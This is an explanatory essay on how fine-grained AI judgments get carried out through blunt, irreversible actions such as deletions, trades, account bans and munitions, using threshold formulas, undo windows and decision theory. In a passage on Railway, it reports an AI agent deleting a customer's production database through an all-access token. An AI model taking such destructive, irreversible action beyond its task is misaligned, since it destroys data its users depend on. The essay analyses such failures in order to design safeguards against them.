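# When precise AI judgments trigger blunt, irreversible actions

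## From judgment to action: the parts of the problem

Many AI systems make fine-grained judgments but can act on them only in blunt ways that are often irreversible. A fraud model may estimate the probability that each account on a platform is fake, while the platform's software can do little with a suspicious account except close it. A language model cleaning up a company's servers may distinguish stale files from live ones quite well but have a credential that only lets it delete whole storage volumes.

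The arrangement is older than language models, but it matters more now that developers connect those models to tools. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper in favour of agents that sometimes decline to act, explains that a chatbot's error is a misstatement, which the user can notice and discard. An agent is a model that can run commands and call other software, so the same error can change an outside system with no way to recover what was there before.

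### Score, threshold, channel, undo

Four parts connect a judgment to its consequences. A model produces a score. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The system acts if the score is above the threshold, and otherwise does nothing or passes the case to a person. The system carries out a decision to act through an action channel, which may be a shell (a program that runs typed commands), an API token (a credential that lets one program send commands to another), a broker's order gateway, a ban button or a munition. The fourth part is a means of undoing the action, which may not exist. Designers can also add an approval gate, a check by a person or a program that must pass before the action runs.

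Improving one part of the problem does not improve the others. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents cope when instructions change mid-task, states this as a proposition. Once an agent has taken a step that has no exact inverse, a better planner, prompt or model cannot make that step easier to undo. Only different tools can, such as tools that come with a way to compensate for each action. A better model may take the wrong step less often, but the step is just as hard to undo when it does.

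### A filter and a mailbox

A spam filter is a simple example that contains all the parts of the problem. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000) tested filters on 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam and 2,412 were legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. One of the filters computed the probability that each message was spam. This probability is the filter's confidence, the probability a system assigns to its judgment being right, where the judgment is "this message is spam". A filter makes a false positive error when it blocks a legitimate message and a false negative error when it lets spam through.

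Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgment is right. For example, nine in ten of the messages that a calibrated filter scores at 0.9 are spam. Discrimination is how well the scores separate the right cases from the wrong ones, whether or not the scores are true probabilities. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, which is 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

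A system can have calibration or discrimination without the other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which predictions are right. A filter that gave all 2,893 messages a score of 0.166 would be calibrated, since about 16.6% of them are spam, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which ones to block. A filter that scored every spam message at 0.3 and every legitimate one at 0.2 would discriminate perfectly, but an operator who read the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.9 would catch no spam.

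Even a well-calibrated system must discard many correct judgments to avoid errors if it is poor at telling the two apart. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with question-answering language models. With a well-calibrated confidence signal, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the valid answers.

The threshold is the confidence above which the system acts. Androutsopoulos and colleagues derived the threshold for their spam filter from how much worse a false positive is than a false negative, which depended on what happened to a blocked message. If the filter deleted it, they treated losing one legitimate message as being as bad as letting through 999 spam messages, which put the threshold at 0.999. If the filter returned the message to its sender with an apology and a private address for resending it,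 0.9 seemed reasonable. If the filter only flagged the message and left it in the inbox, 0.5 would do.

Whether the spam filter was worth using depended on what happened to the messages it blocked. In *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, the same group concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted those messages, even though it caught much of the spam and seldom blocked legitimate mail. With a safety net such as resending, the same kind of classifier made a clear positive contribution.

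Each of those three actions targets a single message. Suppose instead that the filter's only available action is to delete the whole mailbox. If the mailbox is the test collection and the filter identifies all 481 spam messages without error, acting on any one of those correct judgments still destroys 2,412 legitimate messages, even though the filter has no false positives. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999 would not help, because the threshold sets the confidence required to classify one message as spam, and the damage is to the other messages. Deleting a mailbox calls for a judgment about the whole mailbox, but the filter classifies only individual messages.

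### Coarse actions and irreversible actions

Deleting the mailbox is coarse because it affects more than the judgment was about. It may also be irreversible, depending on whether the mail provider keeps a copy. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully restore the earlier state before the harm is done. Two other terms help describe coarseness. Granularity is how small and well aimed the smallest available action is. Blast radius is everything a single action can affect, including things outside its intended target.

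A coarse action can be reversible. When an owner deletes a project on the cloud-hosting platform Railway, the whole project is removed, but only after 48 hours, and the owner can cancel the deletion from the dashboard until then (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway blog, April 2026). Those 48 hours are an undo window, the time during which an action can still be reversed.

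An action can also be narrow and irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the example of a public message. Posting one changes nothing else, and the agent can delete it a minute later, but the people who have already read it still know its contents.

Railway's older API had both faults. Until that April, a request to delete a storage volume through it took effect at once, and the caller could not undo it. An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a Railway customer, this way. The dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours so that it could be undone. The two routes therefore put a similar amount of data at risk and differed only in whether the deletion could be reversed. Railway has since added the delay to the API as well.

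Railway did recover the customer's data, but whether an action counts as reversible can depend on who must be able to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi's strict standard for exact restoration has three requirements: there is a full record of the earlier state, the actor already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. An action that fails this test may still be compensable, meaning that someone can repair part of the harm at a cost, as a shop does when it refunds a wrongful charge. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, began with a simpler test, under which an action was reversible if some later sequence of actions led back to the starting state. According to *POLAR* (2026), later work in planning and reinforcement learning came to treat reversibility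 as a matter of degree.

Many of the tools that agents use leave little to undo. In their draft registry of 536 tools, Waghmare and Sufi put 333 in the lowest class, for tools that only read, and 115 in the highest, which includes any intended delivery of content to outsiders. These labels are provisional and may understate how much is hard to undo. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 67 of the 148 resulting ratings were higher than the registry's and six were lower.

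Irreversibility and coarseness need different fixes. A delay or a backup helps with irreversibility but doesn't reduce the blast radius. Fixing coarseness requires a smaller action, and in software the obstacle is often the permission rather than the tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) looks at agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Users typically choose between approving a tool call once and granting an "Always Allow", which gives the agent far more authority than the current request needs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) also found that agents' permission schemes lack granularity, and that the permissions that take effect can be broader than the ones users pick. In the PocketOS case, the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but according to Abdelwahab, the token creation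 process did not make it obvious which to choose.

### The same chain in four domains

Software agents, trading systems, account bans and weapons all contain the four-part chain, with the faults in different proportions.

| Domain | What the system judges | Smallest available action | What else it affects | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents | Whether a step, such as deleting a file or volume, serves the task | One command or API call, with all the authority of the credential behind it | Everything stored in the same place, and sometimes access to its backups | Deletions, if the service keeps a copy or delays them; disclosures, never |
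| Trading | Whether a security is worth buying or selling at a given price | One order | The counterparty and, if the order is large, the market price | Orders not yet filled; completed trades only under narrow error rules |
| Account bans | Whether a post or an account breaks the platform's rules | Removing a post or adding a strike; for the gravest violations, often closing the account | The holder's other posts, contacts, followers and income | The closure, if an appeal succeeds; lost time and business, mostly not |
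| Weapons | Whether a person or object is a lawful target | One munition | People and buildings within reach of the blast and fragments | Nothing after detonation; some systems let an operator call off a strike before it |

Trading has the finest action of the four, since an order can be for a single share. The main difficulty is undoing a trade. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, covers off-exchange trades in listed shares. An officer can void such a trade if it is "clearly erroneous", and should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of it. Whether a trade counts as erroneous depends mostly on its price. Outside normal market hours, the price must differ from the reference price, usually the last sale, by at least 20% for a share worth up to $25 and at least 6% for one worth more than $50.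 During normal hours, most trades are not open to review at all. If a model buys shares in the wrong company at the going price, the purchase will therefore normally stand. The shares can be sold at whatever price the market then offers, but this compensates for the mistake rather than reversing the trade.

The coarseness of account bans is largely the platform's own choice. The Oversight Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Board's first case about the permanent closure of an account. The Board agreed with the closure, which followed threats of violence against a journalist. But it found that for egregious violations Meta had no option between a permanent ban and its ordinary strike system, and it suggested that a long but time-limited suspension might sometimes be more proportionate. Meta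 already uses timed suspensions on Facebook, though not on Instagram. The Board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said they had lost contacts, followers or income along with an account, and some from people who said they could not appeal or download their content. The Board did not check these claims individually, so they illustrate what people can lose in a ban but don't establish how often bans are wrong.

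In weapons, the coarseness is physical. A factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025) attributes the wide effects of explosive weapons to the munition's destructive radius, inaccurate delivery, and the firing of many munitions at once over an area. Better target recognition changes none of these. Even if a system identified a vehicle correctly and with well-founded confidence, the blast would still reach the people in the building beside it.

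### A pattern without a settled name

Researchers have no agreed term for a precise judgment that triggers a blunt action. The terms in recent work on agents describe related problems. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines "intent-tool mismatch" as a tool call that the standing permissions allow but the user's current request does not. *OverAct* (2026) studies "proactive over-authorization". Both terms concern whether the agent had authority to act, but a fully authorized action can still be much too blunt. Neither term applies easily to munitions.

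Other fields have long studied the parts of this problem. Decision theory covers how to set a threshold based on the harm different errors would do, control engineering how a machine should act on uncertain measurements with the actuators it has, computer security how much authority a program should hold, and safety engineering how to keep a single failure from spreading. Some of their answers need adjusting for agents. Under the rule of least privilege, a program holds only the permissions its task needs, and security engineers can usually list those in advance for a conventional program. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that an agent needs different permissions for each task, so they should last only as long as the task does.

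## How much confidence an action needs

The spam filter's thresholds of 0.999, 0.9 and 0.5 all come from one formula, which weighs the gain from a correct action against the loss from a wrong one. Designers can extend the formula to cover undoing an action, asking a person, or waiting.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system has confidence p that the judgment behind an action is right. If the judgment is right, acting gains B. If it is wrong, acting loses L. Doing nothing counts as zero. On average, acting is worth

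pB − (1 − p)L

and this is above zero only when

p > L / (L + B)

For the filter that deleted blocked mail, L was 999 and B was 1, which gives a threshold of 0.999. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so doubling both doesn't change it.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave a general version of this rule for machine-learning classifiers, with a separate cost or benefit for each combination of decision and truth. In his credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank therefore needs a different threshold for each size of payment, even with the same model and the same scores. It should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment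 if the chance is above only about 4%. Many of the large payments it refuses will be legitimate, which is acceptable because wrongly refusing a large payment costs much less than wrongly approving one.

Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different starting points, and recommends measuring them all from the state of affairs just before the decision. Refusing to act is then worth zero, and the gain missed by refusing is already in the formula as B. A designer who also enters that missed gain as a penalty for refusing counts it twice, which lowers the threshold to L/(L + 2B). With L = 9 and B = 1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.82.

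He advises training the classifier on the data as they come and applying the costs afterwards, to the probabilities it produces. The model then doesn't need retraining when the costs change. If a company adds backups, for example, it can just lower the threshold.

The formula works only if p is a true probability and L includes everything the action damages, which can be a lot when one action bundles many items. It also assumes that the operator cares only about the average result. A company that would not survive a single loss of size L should require more confidence than the formula gives.

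### What an undo is worth

An undo changes the threshold by changing L. Suppose that someone catches and reverses a wrong action with probability u, at a cost of r, and that the action otherwise does its full harm H. The average loss from a wrong action is then

L = u·r + (1 − u)·H

Suppose an agent saves $1 by deleting a stale storage volume (B = 1) but destroys data worth $10,000 by deleting a live one (H = 10,000). Without any undo, the threshold is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. If the operator catches and reverses 99% of wrong deletions at $2 each, L falls to 1.98 + 100 = 101.98, and the threshold falls to about 0.990. The table shows how the threshold changes with u when the other figures stay the same.

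| Chance of reversing a wrong deletion (u) | Average loss from a wrong deletion (L) | Threshold | Error rate at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 0.9 | $1,001.80 | 0.9990 | 1 in 1,003 |
| 0.99 | $101.98 | 0.990 | 1 in 103 |
| 0.999 | $12.00 | 0.923 | 1 in 13 |
| 1 | $2 | 0.667 | 1 in 3 |

Lowering the required confidence from 0.9999 to 0.990 lets the agent be wrong about a hundred times as often. It also makes the requirement much easier to check, since showing that a system is right 9,999 times in 10,000 takes a very large number of tests.

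With u at 0.99, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the one wrong deletion in a hundred that nobody reverses. Halving the cost of a reversal to $1 would only lower L to $100.99, while raising u to 0.999 would lower it to $12. An operator with a budget for recovery should therefore usually spend it on making sure wrong deletions are reversed before spending it on making reversals cheaper.

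People can easily overestimate u, because someone has to notice the mistake within the undo window and the restoration then has to work. If people notice 95% of wrong deletions in time and 99% of restorations succeed, u is about 0.94 and the threshold goes back up to 0.998.

H needs similar care because it is the harm in cases where the undo fails, and those may be the worst cases, such as when a credential can delete both a volume and its backups. If the irreversible deletions destroy data worth $50,000 on average, the threshold is again about 0.998, even when u is 0.99. For an action that can be compensated for but not reversed, r must also include any harm that remains after compensation.

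### Asking instead of acting

A system that is unsure can often ask someone. Suppose a question costs k, counting the person's time and the delay, and the answer is always right. The system then acts only where acting is right, so asking is worth pB − k on average. This gives two conditions:

- Asking beats acting when (1 − p)L > k.
- Asking beats refusing when pB > k.

For the volume-deleting agent with its undo, L is $101.98. If a question costs ten cents, the agent should refuse when its confidence is below 0.1, ask when it is between 0.1 and 0.999, and act without asking only above 0.999. Without the option of asking, the threshold for acting was 0.990. At a confidence of 0.995, deleting the volume is better than leaving it, but asking first is better still.

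Often, though, asking isn't worth it. If k is larger than B, the system gains nothing by asking, no matter how unsure it is. An agent that could save a dollar by deleting a volume should not take five minutes of an engineer's time to ask for permission. If its confidence is below the threshold, it should leave the volume alone.

Mistakes by the reviewer also narrow the range of confidence in which asking makes sense. Suppose the reviewer approves every correct deletion but also one in ten wrong ones. Asking then beats refusing only when the agent's confidence is above 0.92, compared with 0.1 for a perfect reviewer. A fallible reviewer is therefore useful for checking proposals that are probably right, but is a poor filter for bad ones.

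The idea of letting a classifier decline goes back to research on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting a pattern rather than classifying it, and how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. The machine rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with this model and recommends the reject option for safety-critical uses, where a wrong prediction can do serious damage. An agent has one more option than a classifier, because it can decline to act by either refusing or asking.

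*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better. The formulas for acting and asking also depend on accurate probabilities. An agent that reports a 0.9995 chance of being right when its true chance is 0.98 will act alone in cases where it should have asked.

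### Waiting for better information

So far we have assumed that the system must decide at once. Often it could wait for better information. Acting irreversibly now then has a further drawback, because the system can't use that information to change its decision.

Suppose an agent is 95% confident that a volume is unused. Deleting it now gains 10 if the volume is unused and loses 100 if it is in use, so deleting has a positive expected value when confidence is above 100/110, or 0.909. The agent's confidence is above that threshold, and deleting now is worth 4.5 on average. But a monthly job will soon show for certain whether anything still uses the volume. Keeping an unused volume until then costs 1 in storage, so deleting it later gains 9. An agent that waits will delete the volume only if it is unused, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 on average. That is almost twice the value of deleting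 now, even though the agent was already confident enough to delete.

In general, if conclusive information is coming and waiting for it gives up an amount d of the gain, acting now is better only when

p > L / (L + d)

In the example, d is 1 and the threshold for deleting immediately is 100/101, or about 0.990. A possible loss is now weighed against only the benefit that would be lost by waiting, rather than the whole benefit of acting.

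Being able to undo an action removes most of the reason to wait. If the operator could restore the volume at a loss of 2 when the monthly job exposed the mistake, deleting it immediately would be worth 9.4, compared with 8.55 for waiting.

Economists worked out this argument for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth, they should count the loss of future options as a cost of logging. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision its "quasi-option value". In the storage example, this value is 5, because waiting is worth 8.55 with the monthly job's report but would be worth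 only 3.55 if the agent learned nothing before deleting the volume.

The effect does not hold in every case, as Larry Epstein showed in 1980. In his example, a person divides a sum of money over three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return, and savings from the second earn an uncertain one. The person learns something about the uncertain return before deciding how much to save in the second period. Saving more at the start keeps more options open, and the prospect of learning does increase early saving among people who don't mind uneven spending. But people who strongly prefer steady spending save less, because the information will make them better off later and they even this out by spending more now.

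Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that such exceptions are rare. Fisher had a stake as co-author of the 1974 paper, but the argument is persuasive for most of the actions considered here. Epstein's exception depends on a preference for steady benefits. The effect holds if the decision-maker simply adds up gains and losses over time, as a company deciding whether to delete a volume normally would. The original result also directly covers all-or-nothing choices, which deletions and account closures usually are. Epstein's examples concern how much to commit, so they are closer to choosing the size of a trade.

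Narain and her colleagues also point out that keeping options open can require doing more now. They discuss a firm that must choose how much machinery to have before it learns the price of its product. If workers cannot easily replace machines, having more machinery lets the firm produce a wider range of output. Copying a volume before deciding what to do with it is a simple example of doing more now to keep options open.

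A more serious objection is that waiting can be irreversible too. Sunstein (2008) makes this point about climate policy in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Greenhouse gases emitted during a delay stay in the atmosphere, but money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either. Judge Richard Posner therefore described early cuts as buying an option, while others used similar reasoning to argue for smaller investments. Similarly, if a platform leaves a suspected scammer's account open for another week, the victims may never get their money back.

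The formula accounts for this through d. If a month's delay lost 8 of the 10 units of benefit in the storage example, the threshold for deleting at once would be 100/108, or 0.926, and an agent with 95% confidence should delete. If the delay would lose the whole benefit, d equals B and the original threshold applies. So a designer cannot assume that inaction is the cautious choice, and has to estimate how much benefit each day of waiting loses.

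An irreversible action requires much more confidence only if the harm it could do is also large. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but that wisdom teeth don't need a special principle to protect them. Similarly, an agent can't unsend a status report, but sending one that is accurate and slightly dull does little harm.

### How courts set the standard of proof

Criminal courts have to turn an uncertain judgment into a severe action, and legal scholars have argued for decades about how certain they should be. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan applied decision theory to the question. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of teaching notes, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt P satisfies

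P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the threshold formula again, with Di in place of L and Dg in place of B. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. According to Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, some people read "beyond reasonable doubt" as roughly this level of confidence.

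Kaplan thought the required probability would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. But most legal systems officially use the same standard for stealing a chocolate bar as for murder. Later writers disagree about whether the standard should rise with the penalty.

The argument for a rising standard is that mistakes do more harm when the penalty is harsher. Fifteen years in prison does far more damage to an innocent person than a $150 fine. Sand and Rose (2003), in *Proof Beyond All Possible Doubt*, proposed that prosecutors meet a stricter standard than reasonable doubt before a court could impose a death sentence. Some evidence suggests that jurors already want more proof when the penalty is harsher. Ross cites a study of more than 200,000 historical cases by Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson, who found that conviction rates for the same crimes rose markedly after the death penalty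 and transportation to penal colonies were abolished. As Ross acknowledges, however, jurors before these changes may have been acquitting people they believed guilty in protest at the punishment.

Kaplan's formula doesn't settle whether more serious crimes need a higher threshold, because both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals do more harm when the crime is serious. Suppose wrongly convicting someone of theft does 10 units of harm and wrongly acquitting a thief does 1, and for murder the figures are 100 and 10. The threshold is 0.91 for both crimes. If acquitting a murderer instead does 50 units of harm, because the murderer may kill again, the threshold for murder drops to 0.67. Larry Laudan used high reoffending rates among violent criminals to argue for a lower standard of proof, and Erik Lillquist made a similar point about terrorism.

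Ross accepts that the arithmetic leads there, and for that reason rejects it as the basis for criminal proof. On his account, a court that convicts someone tells the community that it may blame that person, so the evidence must be strong enough for a reasonable observer to believe the person is guilty. Harsher penalties can raise the standard above that minimum, but the danger of letting a guilty person go can't lower the minimum. That danger can justify precautions that fall short of blame, such as keeping someone out of certain jobs.

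Other judges and scholars reject the idea that more severe consequences should require stronger proof. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case about taking children into care, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the facts needed only to be more likely than not. Baroness Hale wrote that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should change the standard of proof. A mistake either way can seriously harm a child, so there was no obvious reason to favour one side.

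American law gives parents more protection, at least when the state wants to end their rights altogether. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, more than a bare probability. It explained that the minimum standard reflects the importance of the interests at stake and a "societal judgment" about how to share the risk of error. A court can later discharge a care order, while the American proceeding severs the legal bond between parent and child.

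Courts can also respond to doubt by reducing the penalty. Teichman (2018) argues that legislators already do this when they define crimes, by designing prohibitions partly so that more severe sanctions go with greater certainty of guilt. An AI system could grade its actions in a similar way. For example, a platform could limit an account's payments at 0.8 confidence, suspend the account for a week at 0.95 and close it only at 0.999. But this requires tools that can limit or suspend an account as well as close it.

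### Who sets the costs

*Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* reports that after more than half a century of work on decision theory and criminal proof, scholars still disagree about how good or bad the four possible trial outcomes are, and even about which equations to use. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) describes attempts to calculate how probable a future crime must be before a court may impose a preventive sanction, and says that the right standard is still an open question in various legal systems.

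These disputes are mostly about values. Two people can agree that a defendant is 93% likely to be guilty and still disagree about the verdict, because they weigh convicting an innocent person against acquitting a guilty one differently. Some losses are also hard to put on a common scale. Sunstein argues that people who mourn the extinction of a species do not value the species the way they value money, and the same is surely true of a death caused by a weapon. Writing H = 10,000 for such a loss involves a moral choice that the number doesn't show.

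Legal systems at least assign someone to decide how much confidence to require. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described a standard of proof as an instruction to the factfinder about the confidence "our society thinks he should have" in a factual finding. Ross similarly separates the person who designs the standard from the judge or jury who applies it. In an AI deployment, the operator often both sets the standard and applies it, and bears only part of the loss from an error.

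Suppose closing a scammer's account is worth 50 to a platform and its users, and wrongly closing an honest account costs the platform 5 in lost revenue and the account holder 1,000 in lost business. If the platform counts only its own loss, the threshold for closing an account is 5/55, or about 0.09. If it also counts the holder's loss, the threshold rises to 1,005/1,055, or about 0.95, even though the model's scores and calibration are unchanged.

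An operator who chooses a threshold t implicitly judges that a wrong action does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as a right one does good, even if they never write that judgment down. A threshold of 0.9 implies a ratio of nine to one. Elkan notes that standard learning methods, which aim for the highest accuracy, implicitly use 0.5. A platform that closes accounts at 0.5 treats a wrongful closure as doing only as much harm as a rightful one does good.

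## What is lost when the action is broader than the judgment

The threshold formula pairs one judgment with one action. But a single action often covers many things that the system judged separately, and then much of the information in those judgments can go unused.

### A folder of a thousand files

Suppose an agent is clearing a folder of 1,000 files. Deleting a disposable file gains 1 and deleting a needed one loses 500, so the agent should delete a file only if the chance that it is disposable exceeds a threshold of 500/501, or about 0.998. The agent's well-calibrated model gives 900 files a 0.9995 chance of being disposable and the other 100 a 0.905 chance.

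If the agent can delete files one at a time, it deletes the 900 and leaves the 100. Deleting one of the 900 is worth 0.9995 − 0.0005 × 500 = 0.7495 on average, so the total gain is about 675. If the agent can only delete the whole folder, deleting the 900 means deleting the 100 doubtful files too. Deleting one of those is worth 0.905 − 0.095 × 500, or about −46.6, on average, which brings the total to about −3,985. The best choice is then to leave the folder alone and gain nothing, which an agent with no model at all could also have done.

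An average confidence of 99% across the folder is too low to justify deleting all of it. The folder contains about ten needed files, and losing them would do about 4,975 units of harm, while deleting the rest would bring only 990 units of benefit. The benefit from deleting the 900 near-certain files would offset the harm from deleting at most 14 doubtful ones.

A better model would hardly help an agent that can only delete the whole folder. With perfect knowledge of every file, an agent that deletes files individually would gain about 990. The folder-only agent would gain something only if the folder contained at most one needed file, because losing two costs 1,000, which is more than it gains by deleting the other 998. If the files are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,800, so perfect knowledge is worth only about 0.2 on average to this agent.

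Smaller actions help only if their boundaries match the judgments. Suppose the files are in ten subfolders of 100, and the agent can delete only whole subfolders. If all the doubtful files are in one subfolder, the agent can delete the other nine and gain the full 675. If each subfolder contains ten doubtful files, deleting any subfolder loses about 400 on average, so the agent again deletes nothing. An agent that can move files can avoid this by first putting the doubtful ones in a separate folder.

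### Blackwell: information and the decisions it can change

In decision theory, the value of information is the best average result a person can get with it minus the best they can get without it. If the information would never change what they do, its value is zero.

*Comparison of Experiments*, by the statistician David Blackwell (1951), examines when one source of information is better than another for every possible purpose. It uses a definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Source A is more informative than source B if, for every set of available actions, a person using A can achieve any average losses they could achieve using B. Blackwell connected this definition to whether someone with A's results can imitate B by adding random noise, without knowing the truth. If they can, A is always at least as good as B. He proved the converse for problems with two possible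 states of the world, and later work extended this result.

The 1,000 file scores are more informative in this sense than the folder's average score, because the average can be calculated from them. The scores are therefore never worse to have, whatever actions are available, but they aren't necessarily better for a particular set of actions. An agent that can only delete the folder or leave it must reduce all 1,000 scores to one yes-or-no decision, and for that decision they are no more useful than the average.

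In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell introduced weaker comparisons for what he called "k-decision problems". *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) explains that in these comparisons, one source has to be as good as another only for problems with at most k actions.

Blackwell's ranking doesn't measure how much better one source is than another, and it cannot rank many pairs of sources at all. If one model is better at recognising old backups and another is better at recognising temporary files, which one is more useful depends on the folder. The ranking also assumes that whoever uses the information knows what each signal means and makes the best choice.

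### Ashby: counting the responses

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), describes how the number of responses available to a controller limits its control over outcomes. Ashby draws a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the outcome in each cell. He assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. With r disturbances and c responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. For example, a press photographer whose 20 subjects all differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least 20 settings to get uniform negatives.

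A folder of three files has eight possible patterns of needed and disposable files. Each outcome is a pair of lists, one of the needed files the agent deleted and one of the disposable files it left behind. An agent that can delete any combination of files has eight responses, and can always get the perfect outcome, in which both lists are empty. An agent that can only delete everything or nothing has two responses, so Ashby's limit is a minimum of 8/2, or four, different outcomes across the eight patterns. The actual minimum is seven, because the perfect outcome is the only one that both responses can produce.

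Ashby's limit is a minimum that a controller may not be able to reach, and having enough responses doesn't mean having the right ones. The law also covers only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. A controller needs fewer responses if its surroundings absorb some of the disturbances. Ashby allows for this in an extended version, in which each outcome can appear k times in a column and the limit falls to r/(kc).

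Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may make designers miss options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and is mainly about which arrangements of a table are possible. The warning matters more in practice, because a designer who only counted responses might build a separate control for every file when backing up the folder would make most mistakes harmless.

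### When every judgment must be right

In the folder example, the losses add up file by file. Sometimes a single wrong judgment ruins the whole result, such as when a database won't start because one of its files is missing. The system then needs to be confident that all of its judgments are right. If it makes n judgments, each with confidence p, and the errors are independent, its joint confidence is pⁿ.

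Confidence that every judgment is right falls quickly as the number of files grows. A system that is 99.9% sure about each of 1,000 files has only a 37% chance of being right about all of them. To be 95% sure about all 1,000, it would need an error rate of no more than about 1 in 19,500 per file. In the folder example, joint confidence is 64% for the 900 near-certain files and about 1 in 34,000 for the whole folder.

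Errors often have a common cause, though. The 900 files may all score 0.9995 because their names follow a pattern that the model associates with temporary files. If the model is either right about every file that follows the pattern or wrong about all of them, the chance that all 900 are safe to delete is 0.9995, compared with 0.64 if the errors are independent. Deleting all 900 loses an average of 0.45 needed files in both cases, so the expected gain is also the same. But independent errors carry a 36% chance of losing something, usually one file, while a shared error carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing all 900. The difference matters to an operator that could survive losing one file but not all 900.

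Correlation can also make pⁿ far too high. Suppose a folder contains ten versions of a contract, and the model cannot tell which one is the signed original. Each version has a 90% chance of being disposable. The formula gives a 35% chance that all ten are disposable, but the true chance is zero because exactly one of them is the original.

If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the joint confidence can be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − p) (or zero, if that is negative) to p. For the 900 files, the range is 0.55 to 0.9995, and scores for individual files cannot narrow it.

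*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that many kinds of decision need accurate joint predictions, whereas most work on supervised learning aims at accurate predictions for each item separately. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates the difference with two coins that both have a 50:50 forecast for a single flip. If, for example, one coin is fair and the other has either two heads or two tails, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the first and 1 in 2 for the second. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a model can make the best possible predictions for each item and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

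### Adding intermediate actions

If the smallest available action is too blunt, a designer can add an intermediate one. Suppose the agent can also quarantine files, holding them for 30 days before deleting them. Quarantining a disposable file gains 0.9, slightly less than deleting it at once, because the file takes up storage for longer. Quarantining a needed file loses only 5, for the trouble of noticing that it is missing and putting it back.

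Quarantining the whole folder is then worth 990 × 0.9 − 10 × 5, or about 841. This is more than the 675 the agent gained by choosing files individually and deleting them permanently. The table shows the best average result for each combination of actions and knowledge.

| Available actions | Knowing only the average score | Knowing the model's scores | Knowing the truth about every file |
|---|---|---|---|
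| Delete the whole folder | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Delete any file | 0 | 675 | 990 |
| Delete or quarantine any file | 841 | 841 | 990 |

When the agent can quarantine, the model's scores again add nothing, because the agent should quarantine everything with or without them. Even perfect knowledge adds only about 149, compared with 990 before. But the agent does much better than it did without quarantine.

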